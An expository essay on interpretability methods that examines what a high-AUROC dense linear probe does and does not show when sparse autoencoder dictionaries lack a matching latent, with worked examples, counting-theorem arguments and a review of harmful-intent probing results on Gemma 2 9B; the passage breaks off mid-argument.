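# What a successful dense probe does and does not show about a model representing a concept

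## Dense probes, sparse dictionaries and the inference between them

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity to predict some property of the network's input, such as whether a sentence is sarcastic or contains a verb. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns, without labels, to break the same activity into a long list of candidate parts. Both are standard tools for studying what happens inside trained models. Sometimes a probe detects a concept almost perfectly, but researchers search the autoencoder's list and find nothing that corresponds to it. The model may represent the concept and the autoencoder may have missed it, but the probe's accuracy can't establish this because it doesn't show what the probe picked up.

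### Activations and dense probes

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector for each token, called an activation, which usually contains thousands of numbers. Researchers mostly study the activations of the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) point out in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* that there is no particular reason for a concept to line up with a single coordinate of this vector, so a classifier looking for the concept should be able to combine all the coordinates.

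A dense probe has that freedom. For an activation $x$ it computes a score

$$s(x) = w^\top x + b,$$

where $w$ holds one weight per coordinate and $b$ is a constant. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, follow a typical recipe. They run the model on labelled prompts and keep the activation at one layer on the last token, by which point the model has processed the whole prompt. Logistic regression then adjusts $w$ and $b$ so that scores go up on positive examples and down on negative ones, with a penalty on large weights. They set the strength of the penalty on validation data and grade the finished probe on test prompts that played no part in either step.

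The usual measure of a probe's performance is AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A test set with three sarcastic and three sincere sentences has nine such pairs, so a probe that orders eight of them correctly has an AUROC of about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't require choosing a threshold, but it also can't show why one sentence scored higher than another.

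A high AUROC on held-out text means that the label is decodable: a classifier of a stated kind can predict it from the activation. The kind of classifier matters. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) repeats a known point from information theory that if different inputs always produce different activations, anything one can extract from the text one can also extract from the activation. A powerful enough classifier could in principle reconstruct the prompt and judge for itself whether it is sarcastic. The claim that the activation contains information about sarcasm is therefore nearly trivial. The claim that a linear classifier can predict sarcasm from it is substantive, because a neural network is largely built from linear maps and its own later layers could extract the same information with little computation.

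A probe's result depends on the dataset as much as on the classifier. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, writes probing performance as a function of the probe, the model and the data used for each, so a phrase like "the model's score for sarcasm" always leaves out the probe and the data. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with a probe for politicians. If the data contain only people's names, labelled politician or not, the probe cannot distinguish a politician feature in the model from one that responds to anything political. If the negative examples are random tokens instead, it cannot distinguish "politician" from "person", since few random tokens name people.

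### Sparse autoencoders and their latents

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) start from a hypothesis about activations: each one is roughly a sum of a few directions drawn from a very large stock, and each direction stands for something meaningful. If that is right, it should be possible to recover the stock without telling the algorithm what to look for. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, write the two halves of an SAE as

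$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder, on the first line, turns an activation of $n$ numbers into a list of $M$ numbers, with $M$ much larger than $n$. Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ produces one entry of the list, and the function $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero. The decoder multiplies each surviving entry by its own column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ and adds up the results, which gives $\hat{x}$, an approximation of the original activation. Training minimises

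$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|f(x)\|_0,$$

that is, the reconstruction error plus a price $\lambda$ for every nonzero entry. This version relies on a $\sigma$ with a learned threshold for each entry. Other designs keep only the $K$ largest entries, or charge for the total size of the entries instead of their number. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ form the dictionary. In *Gemma Scope*, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, dictionaries run from about 16,000 columns to about a million.

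A latent is one entry of the dictionary, together with the direction it writes and the inputs on which it fires. Lieberum and colleagues prefer this word to "feature" because "feature" also refers to the things the model itself supposedly contains, and the two may not coincide. A latent's encoder row determines when it fires and its decoder column determines what it contributes when it does, but these may not match.

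Nothing in a sparse dictionary's training objective refers to concepts. Training favors a latent when it lowers the reconstruction error by enough to outweigh the sparsity penalty it adds. A concept that matters a great deal to a human reader but barely changes the activation might therefore never get its own latent.

### Searching a dictionary for a concept

The simplest search is for the single latent that best matches the concept. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) does this in two ways. One picks the latent whose encoder row is closest in direction to the weights of a dense probe for the concept. The other uses labelled examples to find the latent that classifies best by itself. Either way, a person or, often now, another language model then reads the texts on which the chosen latent fires and judges whether they share the concept.

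If no single latent is enough, researchers can use a k-sparse probe, a linear classifier restricted to $k$ latents. Gurnee and colleagues introduced the method for individual neurons. Finding the best set of $k$ latents is computationally intractable in general, so researchers use heuristics. Kantamneni and colleagues rank latents by the difference between their average values on positive and negative examples, keep the top $k$, and fit a logistic regression on them. Chanin and colleagues train a probe on all latents with a penalty that drives most weights to zero, then keep the $k$ latents with the largest weights.

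A dictionary null is a search that finds no latent matching the concept. It applies only to one dictionary, one layer and one standard of matching, and that standard is easy to set too strictly. Gurnee and colleagues note that near misses are informative. A latent that fires on nearly all the positives and on many negatives may represent something broader than the concept, or several unrelated things. A latent that is nearly always right when it fires, but doesn't fire on many positives, may represent something narrower, such as French nouns when the target was French text. A researcher who requires an exact match will record a null in both cases.

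Flaws in the labels also affect the search. If every sarcastic sentence in the dataset ends in an exclamation mark, a latent for exclamation marks will top the ranking. The researcher may then record a match or a null result, depending on how carefully they read the examples.

### From a successful probe to a missing concept

This section examines an inference drawn from two results: a dense probe predicts the label on held-out text, and a search of the dictionary finds no matching latent. The inference is that the model has the concept and the dictionary lacks it.

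Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, met this pattern with harmful intent in user prompts, and they did not draw the conclusion: perhaps the SAE had learned the concept badly, they wrote, or perhaps the model has no such basic concept and the probe blends many others. Those two readings can be split further, and there are a couple of less flattering ones. With sarcasm as the concept, the candidates are:

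1. Missing concept: the model has its own variable for the concept, and the dictionary lacks it. *One direction in the activation grows with sarcasm of every kind, and no latent responds to it.*
2. Scattered concept: the model has the variable, and the dictionary spreads it over several latents. *One latent fires on sarcastic product reviews, another on sarcastic replies to politicians, and a few more divide up the rest.*
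3. Combined features: the model has no single variable for the concept, and the probe adds up other features that together predict the label. *The model tracks praise and, separately, bad news, and "Lovely, another flat tyre" scores high on both.*
4. Dataset cue: the probe reads an attribute that goes with the label only in this dataset. *Whoever wrote the sarcastic examples liked exclamation marks.*
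5. Memorised labels: the probe has learned the label of each recurring input on its own. *A few hundred stock phrases such as "oh, brilliant" turn up again and again, and the probe has a stored answer for each.*

The conclusion is fully true only if the concept is missing from the dictionary. If the concept is scattered, the conclusion is partly true, because the dictionary contains the information but spreads it across entries that don't match the concept. In the remaining cases, the probe's success is not evidence of a gap. If the probe succeeded by combining features, the null result is correct, because there was no single variable to find.

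A k-sparse probe's results can be ambiguous whether it performs well or poorly. If ten latents together predict a concept that no single latent predicts well, they may be ten fragments of one variable or ten separate features that happen to combine into a good prediction, and the probe does not distinguish these cases. If the probe performs poorly, the dictionary may not be the reason. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who disputed the DeepMind team's reading of its results, argued that sparse probes might generalise no better than dense ones even if the dictionary decomposed the activations perfectly. On that view, a gap between the two kinds of probe would not necessarily indicate a flaw in the dictionary.

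More than one of these explanations can be true at once. A single weight vector can pick up some real sarcasm, some punctuation and a few memorised phrases, and we can't tell from the AUROC how much each contributes.

### Three meanings of "the model represents the concept"

Part of the trouble is that "represents" has more than one meaning. People in machine learning often call any activation a representation, whatever it does, as Harding observes in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. Philosophers of cognitive science require more. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) uses a working definition in which a representation is an internal state that carries information and plays a role in the system because of the information it carries. Between these two uses are three distinct claims.

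The weakest is that the label is decodable. A successful probe establishes this directly, for that kind of classifier and that kind of data.

A stronger claim is that some internal variable tracks the concept and not its correlates. If the concept is sarcasm, such a variable rises when a sincere sentence becomes sarcastic but does not change when only an exclamation mark is removed. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, calls an attribute like the exclamation mark a nuisance, meaning something distinct from the concept that may be correlated with it. Whether a score measures what it is named after is an old problem in psychological testing, where it is called construct validity.

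A still stronger claim is that the model *uses* that variable, so that changing it would change what the model does. Decodability does not imply use, because an activation can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer reads, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) notes. Use also does not imply that the variable tracks the concept cleanly, since a model may well rely on a direction that mixes sarcasm with punctuation.

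Any weight vector $w$ defines a quantity $w^\top x$, so every successful probe has found a variable in a trivial sense. The probe's formula is the same for a missing concept and for combined features. The difference is whether the model's own computation uses that quantity as a unit, for instance by writing or reading it as a whole.

Harding proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the pattern to misrepresent the property. The first two criteria correspond to decodability and use. The third bears on tracking, because one has to decide what a variable stands for before counting its errors. For example, a variable's response to a sincere "Happy birthday!" is accurate if the variable stands for exclamation marks but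 a mistake if it stands for sarcasm.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives an example of this. If a network almost implements a procedure for judging whether two things are the same, but treats one unequal pair as equal, that misrepresentation helps explain its wrong answer. By contrast, *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves, and it does not include misrepresentation among its conditions for representation. On either view, an AUROC measures agreement with the dataset's labels, so it cannot show which mistakes are mistakes about sarcasm.

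### What held-out success refutes

A high AUROC on a reasonably large held-out test set refutes the hypothesis that the activations hold no linear trace of the label. If that hypothesis were true, the probe could still fit its training data, since thousands of weights can exploit many chance patterns, but those patterns would not carry over to new examples and the held-out AUROC would be near 0.5. However, if the same words occur in both training and test data, memorised answers carry over too. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe can reach high performance by memorising word identities, which is why researchers devised control tasks with random labels.

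A failed probe shows even less than a successful one, because the information may be present in a form that the chosen classifier cannot extract. Belinkov collects examples of papers that took a probe's poor performance as a sign that the information was absent, and Barez and colleagues list this among the inappropriate uses of probing.

How far does a probe's success support the claim that the model has the concept? Neuroscientists have faced a similar question with brain scans. Ritchie and colleagues argue against what they call the decoder's dictum, the principle that decodable information is strong evidence of what a pattern of neural activity represents. Their best example is the primary visual cortex, where the dictum happens to give the right conclusion. This region does encode the orientation of lines, and classifiers can decode orientation from scans of it. But the scans are too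 coarse to resolve the columns of cells that carry the code, and there are several competing explanations of what the classifiers pick up instead, including responses to the edges of the stimulus. The philosopher David Chalmers takes a milder view in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where a successful probe at least tends to suggest representation, subject to the objection that correlations are easy to find.

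These positions are closer than they look. Success eliminates one competitor, the hypothesis that the activation carries nothing relevant, and the probability it frees up goes to all the survivors. A missing concept becomes more likely than it was before, and so does a dataset cue. What does not change much is their standing relative to each other. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{missing} \mid E)}{P(\text{cue} \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid \text{missing})}{P(E \mid \text{cue})} \times \frac{P(\text{missing})}{P(\text{cue})},$$

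where $E$ is the probe's success. Both explanations predict success, so the middle ratio is close to one and the odds stay roughly where they started. The same goes for any other pair on the list.

Adding the dictionary null to $E$ changes the odds less than one would expect, because each explanation can also produce a null. A dense probe succeeding where a k-sparse probe fails even fits memorised labels rather well, since sparse probes have little capacity to memorise, which Gurnee and colleagues count as an advantage. Shifting the odds requires data for which the explanations predict different results, such as sarcastic sentences without exclamation marks, or phrases absent from the probe's training data.

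## Theory: how a probe can be perfect without isolating the concept

A probe can reach an AUROC of 1 and still respond to something other than the concept. Small examples with exact numbers show several ways this can happen, and which property of the data or training procedure is responsible in each case.

### Adding a nuisance to a perfect score

Klein gives the shortest argument. Let $T$ be 1 for a sarcastic sentence and 0 for a sincere one, and let $N$ be 1 if the sentence ends in an exclamation mark and 0 if it doesn't. One probe computes $s_1 = T$. Another computes $s_2 = T + \alpha N$, where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the four possible kinds of sentence get these scores:

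| Sentence | $T$ | $N$ | $s_1 = T$ | $s_2 = T + 0.5N$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere, no exclamation mark | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sincere, exclamation mark | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sarcastic, no exclamation mark | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sarcastic, exclamation mark | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

Sarcastic sentences score at least 1 on $s_2$, and sincere ones score at most 0.5. Every sarcastic sentence therefore ranks above every sincere one, so $s_2$, like $s_1$, has an AUROC of 1. But adding an exclamation mark raises $s_2$ by 0.5, half as much as making a sincere sentence sarcastic does, and doesn't change $s_1$.

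Harder test sentences don't lower the AUROC of $s_2$. Suppose the test set contains only sarcastic sentences without exclamation marks and sincere sentences with them. Their scores under $s_2$ are 1 and 0.5, still in the right order. As long as $\alpha$ is below 1, the same holds for any mixture of the four kinds of sentence, because AUROC only compares positives with negatives and the nuisance changes the order only within each class. Among the sincere sentences, for example, $s_2$ ranks all those with an exclamation mark above all those without one, while $s_1$ gives them all the same score.

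If $\alpha$ is greater than 1, the probe puts some pairs in the wrong order, but the AUROC may barely fall. With $\alpha = 1.5$, the probe puts more weight on punctuation than on sarcasm, so a sincere sentence with an exclamation mark scores 1.5 and a sarcastic one without scores 1. Suppose that 90% of the sarcastic sentences have exclamation marks and 90% of the sincere ones don't. The probe misorders a random pair only if the sarcastic sentence has no exclamation mark and the sincere one does. This happens with probability $0.1 \times 0.1$, so the AUROC is 0.99.

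Real scores are noisy, but the noise may not reveal the mixture. Suppose both scores carry Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. With the same 90% pattern and $\alpha = 0.5$, the AUROC is 0.9998 for $s_1$ and 0.9996 for $s_2$, a difference too small to detect with any ordinary test set. If punctuation and sarcasm are unrelated in the test data, the AUROC for $s_2$ drops to 0.990. That drop is measurable, but I doubt many researchers would be suspicious of a probe that scores 0.990.

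The size of $\alpha$ depends partly on the training data. Suppose the model writes sarcasm along one direction $u$ and exclamation marks along another direction $v$, so that the relevant part of the activation is $x = Tu + Nv$, and let the two directions have length 1 and be perpendicular. A very simple linear probe takes as its weights the average positive activation minus the average negative one. If a share $\rho$ of the positives have exclamation marks and the same share of the negatives lack them, this gives

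$$w = u + (2\rho - 1)\,v, \qquad w^\top x = T + (2\rho - 1)\,N.$$

So $\alpha$ is 0.8 when $\rho$ is 0.9 and zero when $\rho$ is 0.5. Klein's simulation, with noise and several kinds of probe, gives about 0.75 at $\rho = 0.9$.

Balanced data can still give a score that includes the nuisance. If $u$ and $v$ have a nonzero cosine $c$, balanced data give $w = u$, and the score is $T + cN$. The activation still contains a clean readout, because the weights $u - cv$ respond to $T$ but not to $N$. So a nuisance in a probe's score does not prove that the concept and the nuisance are inseparable in the model's activations.

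### Why a wide margin can favour a nuisance

In *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove that a probe trained with one standard rule can use a nuisance feature even when the concept's own feature already separates the classes perfectly and there is no accuracy left to gain. They use this result to show that erasing a concept with the help of a probe can damage other features.

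A linear classifier's boundary is the set of activations it scores as zero, and its margin is the distance from that boundary to the nearest training example. Maximum-margin training chooses the weights that make the margin as large as possible. Logistic regression has a different objective, but on separable data it converges to the same classifier under mild conditions if training continues indefinitely. In practice, people stop training earlier and penalise large weights, so the result holds only approximately for their probes.

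Their Lemma 3.1 makes these assumptions:

- The activations are fixed, and the concept and the nuisance occupy separate coordinates.
- The concept's coordinates separate the classes perfectly on their own.
- The data are centred, so the boundary passes through the origin.
- Among the examples nearest to the boundary of the best concept-only classifier, the nuisance's coordinates also separate the classes.

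If all four assumptions hold, maximum-margin training on all the coordinates gives the nuisance a nonzero weight. The first two make a clean probe easier to get than it is in practice, where activations don't come sorted into coordinates and the concept's feature is rarely perfect. The last one restricts the nuisance only on the nearest examples, which may be very few.

Four training examples, each written as (concept, nuisance), are enough to show the effect. The positives are $(1, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$, and the negatives are $(-1, -1)$ and $(-3, 1)$. A classifier that uses only the concept axis gets all four right. Their distances from its boundary are 1, 3, 1 and 3, so its margin is 1. The nearest examples are $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, which the nuisance also separates. A classifier that weights the two axes equally puts all four examples at a distance of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ from its boundary,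 which is the largest possible margin. Maximum-margin training therefore picks a probe that relies on the nuisance as much as on the concept.

Tilting the boundary gradually shows where the extra margin comes from. Let the weights be $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, with $\theta = 0$ for the concept axis alone. The distances are

$$\text{near examples: } \cos\theta + \sin\theta, \qquad \text{far examples: } 3\cos\theta - \sin\theta.$$

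At 10 degrees, the near examples' distance has risen from 1 to 1.16, while the far examples' distance has fallen from 3 to 2.78. For small angles, the loss in $\cos\theta$ is tiny compared with the gain in $\sin\theta$, and the far examples can lose some distance without becoming the nearest. The two distances are equal at 45 degrees. The proof by Kumar and colleagues uses the same idea in any number of dimensions: a small enough tilt always moves the nearest examples farther away without making any others the new nearest.

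The probe with the wider margin can misclassify new data. The concept axis alone correctly classifies a new positive at $(1, -1.5)$, which is as far from that axis's decision boundary as the nearest training examples. The maximum-margin probe weights both coordinates equally, so it gives this point a sum of $-0.5$ and classifies it as negative. Even this mistake may not lower AUROC, because $-0.5$ is still above the training negatives, which both have sums of $-2$. AUROC drops only when the test set also contains a negative such as $(-1, 1.5)$, whose sum of $0.5$ is higher than the new positive's.

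In this example the nuisance is *uncorrelated* with the label, since each class has one example with a nuisance value of 1 and one with $-1$. The difference-of-averages probe from the previous example would give the nuisance no weight, because the class averages are $(2, 0)$ and $(-2, 0)$. A maximum-margin probe can therefore still use the nuisance even when the dataset is balanced. Hard examples of both classes with both values of the nuisance would prevent this. If we add a positive at $(1, -1)$ and a negative at $(-1, 1)$, the concept axis is optimal again, because any tilt that moves $(1, 1)$ away from the boundary brings $(1, -1)$ closer. Kumar and colleagues show that when the concept has a single coordinate, the nuisance gets weight if and only if it separates the nearest examples.

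### A label made of several topics

In the cases so far, the model has its own variable for the concept, and the probe picks up other information along with it. In the combined-features explanation, a probe can be perfect even though the model has no such variable.

Suppose a dataset labels prompts as harmful if they ask for help with weapons, drugs, fraud, hacking or stalking. The five topics are equally common among the harmful prompts and never overlap. The model represents each topic but has no variable for harm in general. The dictionary has one latent for each topic, which is 1 on that topic and 0 otherwise.

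A search for a single latent will do badly. The weapons latent fires on a fifth of the positives and on no negatives. In a random pair, the positive is about weapons with probability 0.2 and wins outright; otherwise both prompts score 0, and a tie counts as half a win. The AUROC is

$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6.$$

The sum of the five latents is 1 on every positive and 0 on every negative, so its AUROC is 1. A dense probe can learn the same sum by adding the five topic directions. The dictionary contains everything the model contains, but a researcher who compares the probe's AUROC of 1 with the best single latent's 0.6 may conclude that the dictionary lacks the concept of harm.

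A k-sparse probe makes this visible if the researcher plots its AUROC for several values of $k$. As long as it picks topic latents, the result is

$$\text{AUROC}(k) = 0.5 + 0.1k \quad \text{for } k \le 5,$$

which gives 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1. After that the curve is flat. With unequal topics the rule is 0.5 plus half the share of positives that the chosen latents cover. If weapons made up 60% of the positives and the other topics 10% each, the curve would run 0.8, 0.85, 0.9, 0.95 and 1. Compare a model that does have a general variable for harm, and a dictionary with no trace of it. However many latents the k-sparse probe adds, its curve levels off below the dense probe. A curve that catches up after five latents rules that out, at least for this label and this dataset.

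The probe's success can't rule out that the concept is scattered across the five topics, because every number above could be the same in that case. A prompt about a sixth topic, such as blackmail, would help distinguish the two cases, since a general variable should respond to it while the sum of the five topics would stay at zero.

Latents with the same AUROC can differ in how often they are right when they fire. The weapons latent has an AUROC of 0.6 and fires only on harmful prompts. A latent that fires on 60% of harmful prompts and 40% of harmless ones also has an AUROC of 0.6, but it is barely better than chance. Filtering latents by an AUROC threshold treats the two alike. Precision, the share of a latent's firings that fall on positive examples, distinguishes them.

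The method for choosing latents can also distort the curve. Under the difference-in-averages ranking of Kantamneni and colleagues, each topic latent has a gap of 0.2. A latent that detects requests for instructions and fires on 80% of harmful prompts and 50% of harmless ones would have a gap of 0.3, so it would rank above the topic latents even though it isn't part of the definition of harm. With a few dozen latents like that, all five topics could fall outside the top $k$, and the curve would level off early because of the ranking rather than the dictionary.

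### More weights than examples

Memorised labels raise a different problem, namely how much a linear classifier can fit when there is nothing to find. Thomas Cover's function-counting theorem of 1965 gives an exact answer. Take $p$ training examples and a classifier with $d$ weights. There are $2^p$ ways to assign the examples to two classes. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, state the number of these that the classifier can separate perfectly as

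$$C(p, d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{p-1}{k}.$$

The underlying geometry is much older. Cover and Efron trace the two- and three-dimensional cases to Jakob Steiner in 1826. The formula requires the examples to be in general position, meaning that any $d$ or fewer of them are linearly independent. It also requires the boundary to pass through the origin. A probe with a constant term meets this second condition if we append a 1 to every activation, so that the constant counts as one more weight.

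Four points in a plane, no three of them on a line, provide a simple check. A straight line has three weights, one for each coordinate and one constant, so it can produce $C(4, 3) = 2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14$ of the 16 possible labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions are the labellings that put one pair of opposite corners in one class and the other pair in the other class.

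Dividing the formula by $2^p$ gives the share of labellings that a linear classifier can separate, which equals the probability of getting fewer than $d$ heads in $p - 1$ tosses of a fair coin. This share is 1 when $p$ is no larger than $d$ and exactly one half when $p = 2d$. When $d$ is large, the share falls abruptly from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $p$ grows, and *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) describes the change as approaching a step at twice the dimension.

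Each Gemma 2 9B activation has 3,584 numbers, so a dense probe on it has 3,585 parameters, including the bias. Training sets for such probes often have fewer examples than that; Klein used samples of 2,000.

| Training examples | Share of all labellings a dense probe can fit perfectly |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | all |
| 2,000 | all |
| 4,000 | all but fewer than one in $10^{500}$ |
| 7,170 | half |

For 4,000 examples, the condition is fewer than 3,585 heads in 3,999 coin tosses. The mean is about 2,000 heads and the standard deviation is 32, so the threshold is about 50 standard deviations above the mean. The bell-curve approximation in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* also puts the share so close to 1 that the difference doesn't matter in practice.

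A probe without a weight penalty could fit the training set perfectly even if coin flips replaced the sarcasm labels, so a perfect fit there is no evidence that the model represents sarcasm.

Activations may not be in general position, however. Häberle and Bölcskei show that fewer labellings are separable when the data have low-dimensional structure. If the activations all lay in a 500-dimensional subspace, the halfway point would come at 1,000 examples. Fitting random labels on 4,000 would be practically impossible, so a perfect fit would be evidence that the labels were related to the activations. Real activations are probably in between, with most of their variation in a limited number of directions and a little in the rest. A probe needs very large weights, which the usual penalty discourages, to use the directions with little variation. It is therefore hard to tell from the width alone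 how much a practical probe can memorise.

The theory also covers what happens to a new example. Häberle and Bölcskei follow Cover in calling a new point ambiguous if some perfect classifier of the training set labels it positive and another labels it negative. In the limit of large $d$ and general position, for a randomly chosen separable labelling, the probability of this is

$$P = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p/d \le 2,\\[2pt] \dfrac{1}{p/d - 1} & \text{if } p/d > 2. \end{cases}$$

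At three examples per weight it is still a half, and it falls to a tenth only at eleven examples per weight, or about 39,000 for Gemma 2 9B. With 4,000 examples or fewer, fitting the training set puts almost no constraint on how the probe classifies the next sentence. Its answer depends on which of the many perfect solutions the training rule selects, such as a rule that prefers wide margins.

This is why the evidence comes from held-out data. With coin-flip labels, the expected held-out AUROC is 0.5 whatever the probe's capacity. If the test set has 500 positives and 500 negatives, the standard deviation under chance is about 0.018, so a score of 0.95 would be about 25 standard deviations above chance. Luck is a more plausible explanation when the test set is small. With 25 of each class the standard deviation is 0.08, and a researcher who tries forty layers and reports the best one will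 quite often see 0.65 or more even with random labels.

Recurring inputs are the exception, because memorising their labels can greatly raise test accuracy. Suppose each word has a fixed label, as in a simple part-of-speech task, and 90% of the test words also occur in the training data. A probe that has memorised arbitrary labels for those words and guesses between two labels for the rest would be right about 95% of the time. Near-copies, such as hundreds of prompts generated from one template, have the same effect if their activations are close enough.

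### How often this happens

The counting theorem also suggests that the condition in Kumar's lemma is easy to meet. A classifier that uses only a few concept coordinates usually has only a handful of examples nearest its boundary, while the activation has thousands of other coordinates. If those examples are in general position in those other coordinates, some combination of the coordinates will separate them whatever their labels are. We should therefore expect a maximum-margin probe on a wide activation to give at least some weight to features other than the concept.

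But the lemma guarantees only that the weight is not zero, so it could be as small as 0.001. The weights in the four-point example are equal because of the particular points used, and the 0.5 in $T + 0.5N$ comes from the choice of $\alpha$. The mathematics does not show that probes usually rely on a nuisance enough to matter, or that most labels are unions of topics with no underlying variable. On real text, Klein found that the systematic shift from a nuisance mostly disappeared when the nuisance and the concept were uncorrelated in the training data, though some of it remained for restaurant reviews.

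## Comparisons of dense probes with dictionary latents on the same data

Researchers can measure how much a dictionary misses by comparing a dense probe with an SAE-based probe on the same activations and labels. Several groups have done this since early 2025. The dense probe usually does better, but the margin depends heavily on how the researchers search the dictionary, and sometimes on flaws in the data.

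### Harmful intent in user prompts

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted a practical task on which SAEs might have an advantage, so they chose detecting harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. A prompt counted as harmful if the user asked for help with something harmful, whether or not the model complied. The team expected a probe on a handful of latents to be less able than a dense probe to rely on spurious correlations, and therefore to work better on unfamiliar prompts.

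The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a collection of requests that chat models should refuse, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. The team also reworded prompts, either to disguise a harmful request or to keep alarming text but ask only for a harmless operation on it. The training set had 4,046 examples and the validation set had 1,014. The out-of-distribution (OOD) test used another 3,850 examples from different collections, including one of toxic-looking prompts that models often refuse by mistake, and its rewordings didn't appear in the training data.

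At layer 20, the dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 on the OOD set. Single latents did much worse and couldn't fit even the training set. Five latents together closed most of the gap, and about twenty could fit the training set and did nearly as well on new prompts of the same kinds. The team had predicted that these k-sparse probes would do better than the dense probe on the OOD set, but they did distinctly worse. Choosing the latents by the difference in averages or by a penalised regression gave similar results, so a bad ranking of latents is unlikely to explain the gap.

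Memorised labels can't explain the dense probe's OOD score, because the OOD prompts were new, and neither can a quirk found only in HarmBench or Alpaca. A cue that most collections of harmful prompts share, such as common phrasing, could still explain it.

The weaker transfer of the k-sparse probes is compatible with a missing concept, a scattered concept or combined features. In each case, the chosen latents are those that mattered most in the training data, and a dense probe could transfer better because it can also use many weaker signals.

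One possible cause of the null result was the SAEs' training data. The original Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat model had been trained on its activations on general pretraining text formatted as user prompts, and not on conversations. The team trained new SAEs from scratch on chat data and also finetuned the old ones on it, and both methods helped about equally. Finetuning closed roughly half the gap to the dense probe, and in some cases the best single latent came close to the dense probe on the OOD set. The model hadn't changed, so part of the original null result came from the dictionary's training data.

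Adding the probe's own prompts to the finetuning data did not significantly narrow the remaining gap, and neither did resetting some latents so that they could learn something new. This is some evidence against the idea that the SAE had seen too few harmful prompts, although the team warned that its setup may be too noisy to detect modest improvements.

### Probing the reconstruction

A k-sparse probe has access to the activation only through the dictionary's latents, and it can use only $k$ of them. Smith and colleagues removed the limit on the number of latents by training a dense probe on $\hat{x}$, the SAE's reconstruction of the activation. This probe has as many weights as a dense probe on the original activation and can use the contributions of all the latents, so a worse result must come from the reconstruction. The table gives the loss in AUROC compared with the probe on the original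 activation.

| SAE | Training set | Test set | OOD set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Finetuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The losses on familiar prompts are negligible. On the out-of-distribution set, a loss of 0.048 lowers the AUROC from 0.999 to about 0.95, so the probe goes from misordering at most one pair in a thousand to about one in twenty. Finetuning recovers less than a fifth of that loss.

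Predictive information is missing, in the sense that the same recipe applied to the same examples now gives a worse classifier. But this information need not be a variable for harmful intent. The model in the earlier example represents several harmful topics and has no variable for harm in general. If the SAE failed to reconstruct one topic, say stalking, harmful prompts about stalking would tie with harmless ones, and the AUROC would fall by half of stalking's share of the harmful prompts. If that share were 0.4% in the test set and 10% in the OOD set, the losses would be 0.002 and 0.05, very close to the measured ones. These shares are invented, but they show that a dictionary can produce such losses by failing to reconstruct just one of the topics the label covers.

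The OOD loss may also overstate how much information is gone. A probe trained on the reconstruction still fits the familiar prompts almost perfectly, but many different directions would fit them that well. Training may have found one that transfers badly even though the reconstruction still contains a better one. Training a probe on reconstructions of some OOD prompts and testing it on the others would help show whether the information is gone or the first probe missed it.

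Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the part of an activation $x$ that an SAE fails to reconstruct, $e = x - \hat{x}$, in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, including layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They fitted a linear map to predict $e$ from $x$. On held-out activations, it explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in $e$, depending on the SAE. A linear map could not do this if the error were mostly random noise. They concluded that there are large linear subspaces that SAEs mostly fail to learn.

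The cosine between the predicted error and the activation was about 0.5. It would be near 1 if the SAEs only reproduced every direction a little too weakly. Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the originals, but this shrinkage does not fully explain the predicted error.

Engels and colleagues trained two new SAEs on the reconstruction error of a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents, one on the linearly predictable part of the error and the other on the remainder. The SAE trained on the predictable part left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the other, and its latents scored about five percentage points higher on an automated interpretability test. These differences are small, but they fit the idea that the predictable part contains more features that the dictionary has not yet learned. The predictable part also shrinks as dictionaries grow, whereas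 the unpredictable part stays roughly constant in the middle layers when sparsity is fixed.

For any probe direction $w$,

$$w^\top x = w^\top \hat{x} + w^\top e.$$

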